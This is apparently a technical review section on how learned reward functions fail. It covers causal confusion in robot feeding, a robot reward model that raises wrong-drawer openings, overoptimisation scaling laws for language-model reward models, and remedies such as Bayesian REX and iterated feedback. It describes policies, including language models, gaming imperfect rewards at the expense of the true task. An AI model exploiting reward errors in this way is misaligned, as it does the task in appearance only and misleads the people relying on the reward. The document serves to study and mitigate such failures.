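### Features that accompany success

A learned reward can do well on new data and still train a bad policy, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Few if any of the training runs took the spoon behind the head, so the distance in front of the mouth was a good guide to progress, with 10 cm better than 20 cm and 0 cm best. But the learned reward relied on the signed distance, which made −20 cm, behind the head, better than 0. The trained policy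 moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

The researchers added noise to an expert program to produce runs of varying quality, much as D-REX does with a clone, and used the true reward to determine which of two runs was better. They trained each learned reward on 52,326 comparisons. The table gives percentages.

| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
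|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

Poor policy training does not explain the low success rates. In the feeding task, the failing policy, which was trained on the learned reward, had a learned return of 277, while the policy trained on the true reward had only 124. Optimising the learned reward more thoroughly would not have brought the food to the mouth.

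Irrelevant information made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the learner could see the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, which do not affect the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy. To do this, an engineer must know which features are irrelevant. Tien and colleagues found that hiding a relevant feature can also lead to a bad reward.

A wrong reward can still train a good policy in one environment but fail in another. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward for a small gridworld that closely matched the true one in its original setting, although it had picked up a coincidental pattern. Adding a second goal distorted the reward's scores, but it still trained a good policy. In a gridworld with an object that destroys the goal, the same reward would have led the agent to that object, for a true return of zero.

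### When success and failure rise together

Current reward models for robots have a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the scores of Robometer, which rates a robot's camera images against a written instruction. The simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

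The other failures, in which the robot achieved little, explain this. Before training, the average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose training multiplies the frequency of each run by exp(2 × its score) and then rescales the total to 100%. If every run had the average score for its kind, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both replacing low-scoring failures.

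The usual checks would not have revealed a problem with this reward. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, and the success rate rose during training. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% after training on completion.

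Luo and colleagues propose a check to do before training. Someone labels a few hundred runs of the initial policy and compares the average score of each kind of failure with that of the runs it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This prediction was right in all nine of their simulated studies, and in seven they made it before training. In one study, robots had to stack a particular cube, and training raised the rate of stacking the wrong one from 20% to 69%.

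They also found a fix, which was to put every object the instruction did not name back where it started after each simulated run, then have Robometer score new images of the result. With this fix, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The fix requires a simulator, and both the fix and the check require someone to think of the failure in advance. For example, checking for wrong drawers would not reveal that a robot pulls the right drawer too hard.

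### Rewards that fail a new learner

Many methods train a reward and a policy together. The policy trains on the current reward, a judge compares some of its latest runs, and those comparisons are used to update the reward. A good final policy does not prove that the final reward could train another policy.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the finished reward and training new policies on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, they varied how much they trained the original policy while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse.

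They suggest that this happened because the comparisons were too narrow. With the most practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, so comparing them gave little information about how to get from bad running to good. Similarly, a reward learned only from nearly perfect grasps of a cup might rank those grasps correctly without guiding an untrained robot towards the cup.

This failure mainly matters to someone who wants to use the reward with a different robot or a better training algorithm, because anyone who can keep the original policy can discard the reward. T-REX finishes learning the reward before it trains a new policy on it, so this objection does not apply to its successes.

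A more recent method did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and the results were nearly optimal in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training continued much longer than it had while the reward was being corrected.

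### A small average error can permit a large loss

A learned reward can be right almost everywhere and still lead to a terrible policy, because optimisation can push the policy towards the rare cases where the reward is wrong. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose about half of a robot's attempts to grasp a cup succeed, with a true value of 0.9, and about half miss, with a true value of 0. The learned reward matches these values. But in one attempt out of 10,000, the robot wedges the cup against the saucer. The true value is 0, but on camera it looks like a perfect grasp, so the learned reward is 1. The average squared error across all attempts is only 0.0001.

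Now suppose the robot simulates several attempts and carries out the one with the highest learned reward.

| Attempts simulated | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A little searching doubles the true reward, because the robot avoids ordinary misses. Much more searching almost always finds a wedged cup.

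Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that cleverer selection cannot fully solve this problem. They consider a learner that can draw answers from a starting policy and score them with an imperfect reward. For any way of choosing, there are cases where the result falls short of a better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

Here ε² is the average squared error over the starting policy's answers, and C measures how rarely the starting policy gives the better policy's answers. If the better answer turns up once in 16 attempts, C is 16, and an error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.01. If it turns up once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and the same error gives a bound of 0.25. The same average accuracy therefore offers much less protection when the learner has to find unusual answers to improve.

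Conversely, a large error can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, so choosing the highest-scoring answer works as well as before. The damage depends on which behaviours the errors favour. Even a constant can matter if it is added at each step and runs differ in length, as in the games where T-REX may have benefited from a survival bonus.

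### The overoptimisation curve

The rise and fall in the cup example also occurs in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons and optimised answers against these smaller models.

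They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final policy and the initial one. The gain in true score closely followed

- d(α − βd) when the system chose the best of n answers;
- d(α − β log d) when it used reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors erode it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of n answers raises the true score by at most 1, at d = 2. By d = 4, the gain has disappeared. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

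Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the true score fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

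Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured more precisely how much data helps. Their simulated judge had 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They chose among existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train policies or use human judges.

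A reward model that scores better on a test set does not always train a better policy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before judging did consistently better in validation than those that judge immediately, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train a policy.

### The cost of staying close

A common precaution is to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, as Stiennon and colleagues did when training a model to summarise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

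Such a penalty treats good and bad new behaviour alike. Making an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 attempts occur every time requires a divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2. A limit strict enough to stop a policy from wedging the cup every time would therefore also stop it from consistently using an excellent new grasp that was equally rare.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit on divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising it by only about 4.6. Limiting divergence does not remove an error that training exploits from the beginning. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance at every stage Luo and colleagues measured.

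Huang and colleagues developed a more selective form of caution, which discounts high scores for answers that the starting policy rarely gives. As the number of candidate answers grew, accuracy on mathematics questions rose and then fell with ordinary selection, but levelled off with their method. The method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, but someone has to set the degree of caution, and too much would reject rare but correct answers.

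### Keeping many possible rewards

Another remedy is to keep many rewards that fit the evidence and avoid behaviour on which they disagree. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called Bayesian REX. Like T-REX, it starts with ranked demonstrations. It trains a network to describe each game screen by 64 features, freezes the network, and draws up to 200,000 sets of feature weights, favouring those that agree with the rankings. Drawing 100,000 sets took about five minutes on a laptop.

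Each set of weights is a possible reward, so any policy has a range of possible returns. Brown and colleagues looked at the average and the 5th percentile, which is the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. The table compares policies not trained on these rewards with one trained on the most probable reward.

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
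|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing for almost 100,000 steps scores well on average across the plausible rewards. The 5th percentile of its scores reveals the mistake, because some of those rewards rate this behaviour as terrible.

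In Breakout, the same caution would mean choosing the partly trained policy over one that scores almost ten times as much. No demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower ones. The researchers then added one run by the high-scoring policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. The 5th percentile for the high-scoring policy rose to 289.1, and the average for the idle one fell to −5.0.

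Bayesian REX can assess a policy after training, but later methods use the range of rewards during training. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the expected return against the average return under the least favourable rewards, with weights chosen by the user. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends this to larger tasks. It did better than Bayesian REX when the preferences were ambiguous, although the reported result used the weighting that worked best.

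In theory, caution also reduces the range of behaviour that the data must cover. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a cautious learner with one that simply maximises the learned reward. The cautious learner needs good data only on what the best policy does, while the other also needs data on any behaviour that a candidate reward might favour. However, the cautious method is harder to implement.

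Disagreement between learned rewards can only reveal errors they do not share. McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks in a two-room world where the agent should stay in one room. Single networks sometimes gave high rewards in the room with little data, and new policies went there. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original. But if every training run brings a spoon from the front, all five networks may learn the same signed distance and give the highest reward at the back of the head.

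### Asking people again

The two extra rankings in Breakout were so useful because they covered behaviour missing from the demonstrations. Researchers can collect such feedback routinely by having people judge the learner's new behaviour, updating the reward and then continuing training.

Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds would add βd log k to the true score if every round behaved the same way. A second round would add 0.69βd, but a fourth would add only 0.29βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later ran four rounds with small language models and a simulated judge. In each round, the judge compared new answers for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation became less severe, but some remained after the fourth round, and improvements levelled off after about three.

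The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting from the original policy each round. Restarting is safe but discards the policy's progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after exploiting a bad reward.

Updating a learned reward with new judgements may help only briefly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward on an expert model's numerical scores and updated it repeatedly. Each update realigned the reward, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 training steps. A reward that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much less prone to overoptimisation.

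Real people could face a lot of work, since they would have to keep judging for as long as new errors appeared in training, and they would have to notice those errors. Someone who believes that a hovering robot hand has grasped the ball will make the same mistake in every round. The simulated judges in these studies cannot be deceived like this, because their judgments define what is correct.

### When is copying safer?

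Copying has risks too. A clone can repeat a demonstrator's bad habits, and a small error can lead to larger ones by taking it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. In HalfCheetah, the clone did much worse than the demonstrations it came from.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared copying demonstrations with copying them and then training further on a reward learned from comparisons of play. Further training did better than copying alone in six of nine games, even with the fewest comparisons. In Private Eye, which requires wide exploration to find rewards, it made play considerably worse unless the demonstrations were also used as examples of preferred play.

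The choice between copying the demonstrations and training on the learned reward depends on the likely gain and on how bad failure would be. Suppose copying is worth 0.6, a policy trained on a good reward is worth 0.9, and one trained on a bad reward is worth 0. Training on the reward is then better on average if the reward has more than a 67% chance of being good. If a bad policy is instead worth −10, perhaps because the robot could injure someone, that chance has to exceed 97%.

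Acting on the learned reward therefore makes most sense when the demonstrators are poor, the learner can practise without doing harm, and people can recognise a bad result. A video game or a simulated robot often meets these conditions. Copying the demonstrators is safer when they are already competent, a mistake would be hard to undo, and nobody can test new behaviour first. In the game Hero, where T-REX failed completely, a cautious user would have kept the demonstrator's strategy.

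If users can test both the clone and the policy trained on the reward, they can watch runs of each and keep the clone unless the other policy is clearly better. This catches common failures more reliably than rare ones. If a policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average, someone who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.
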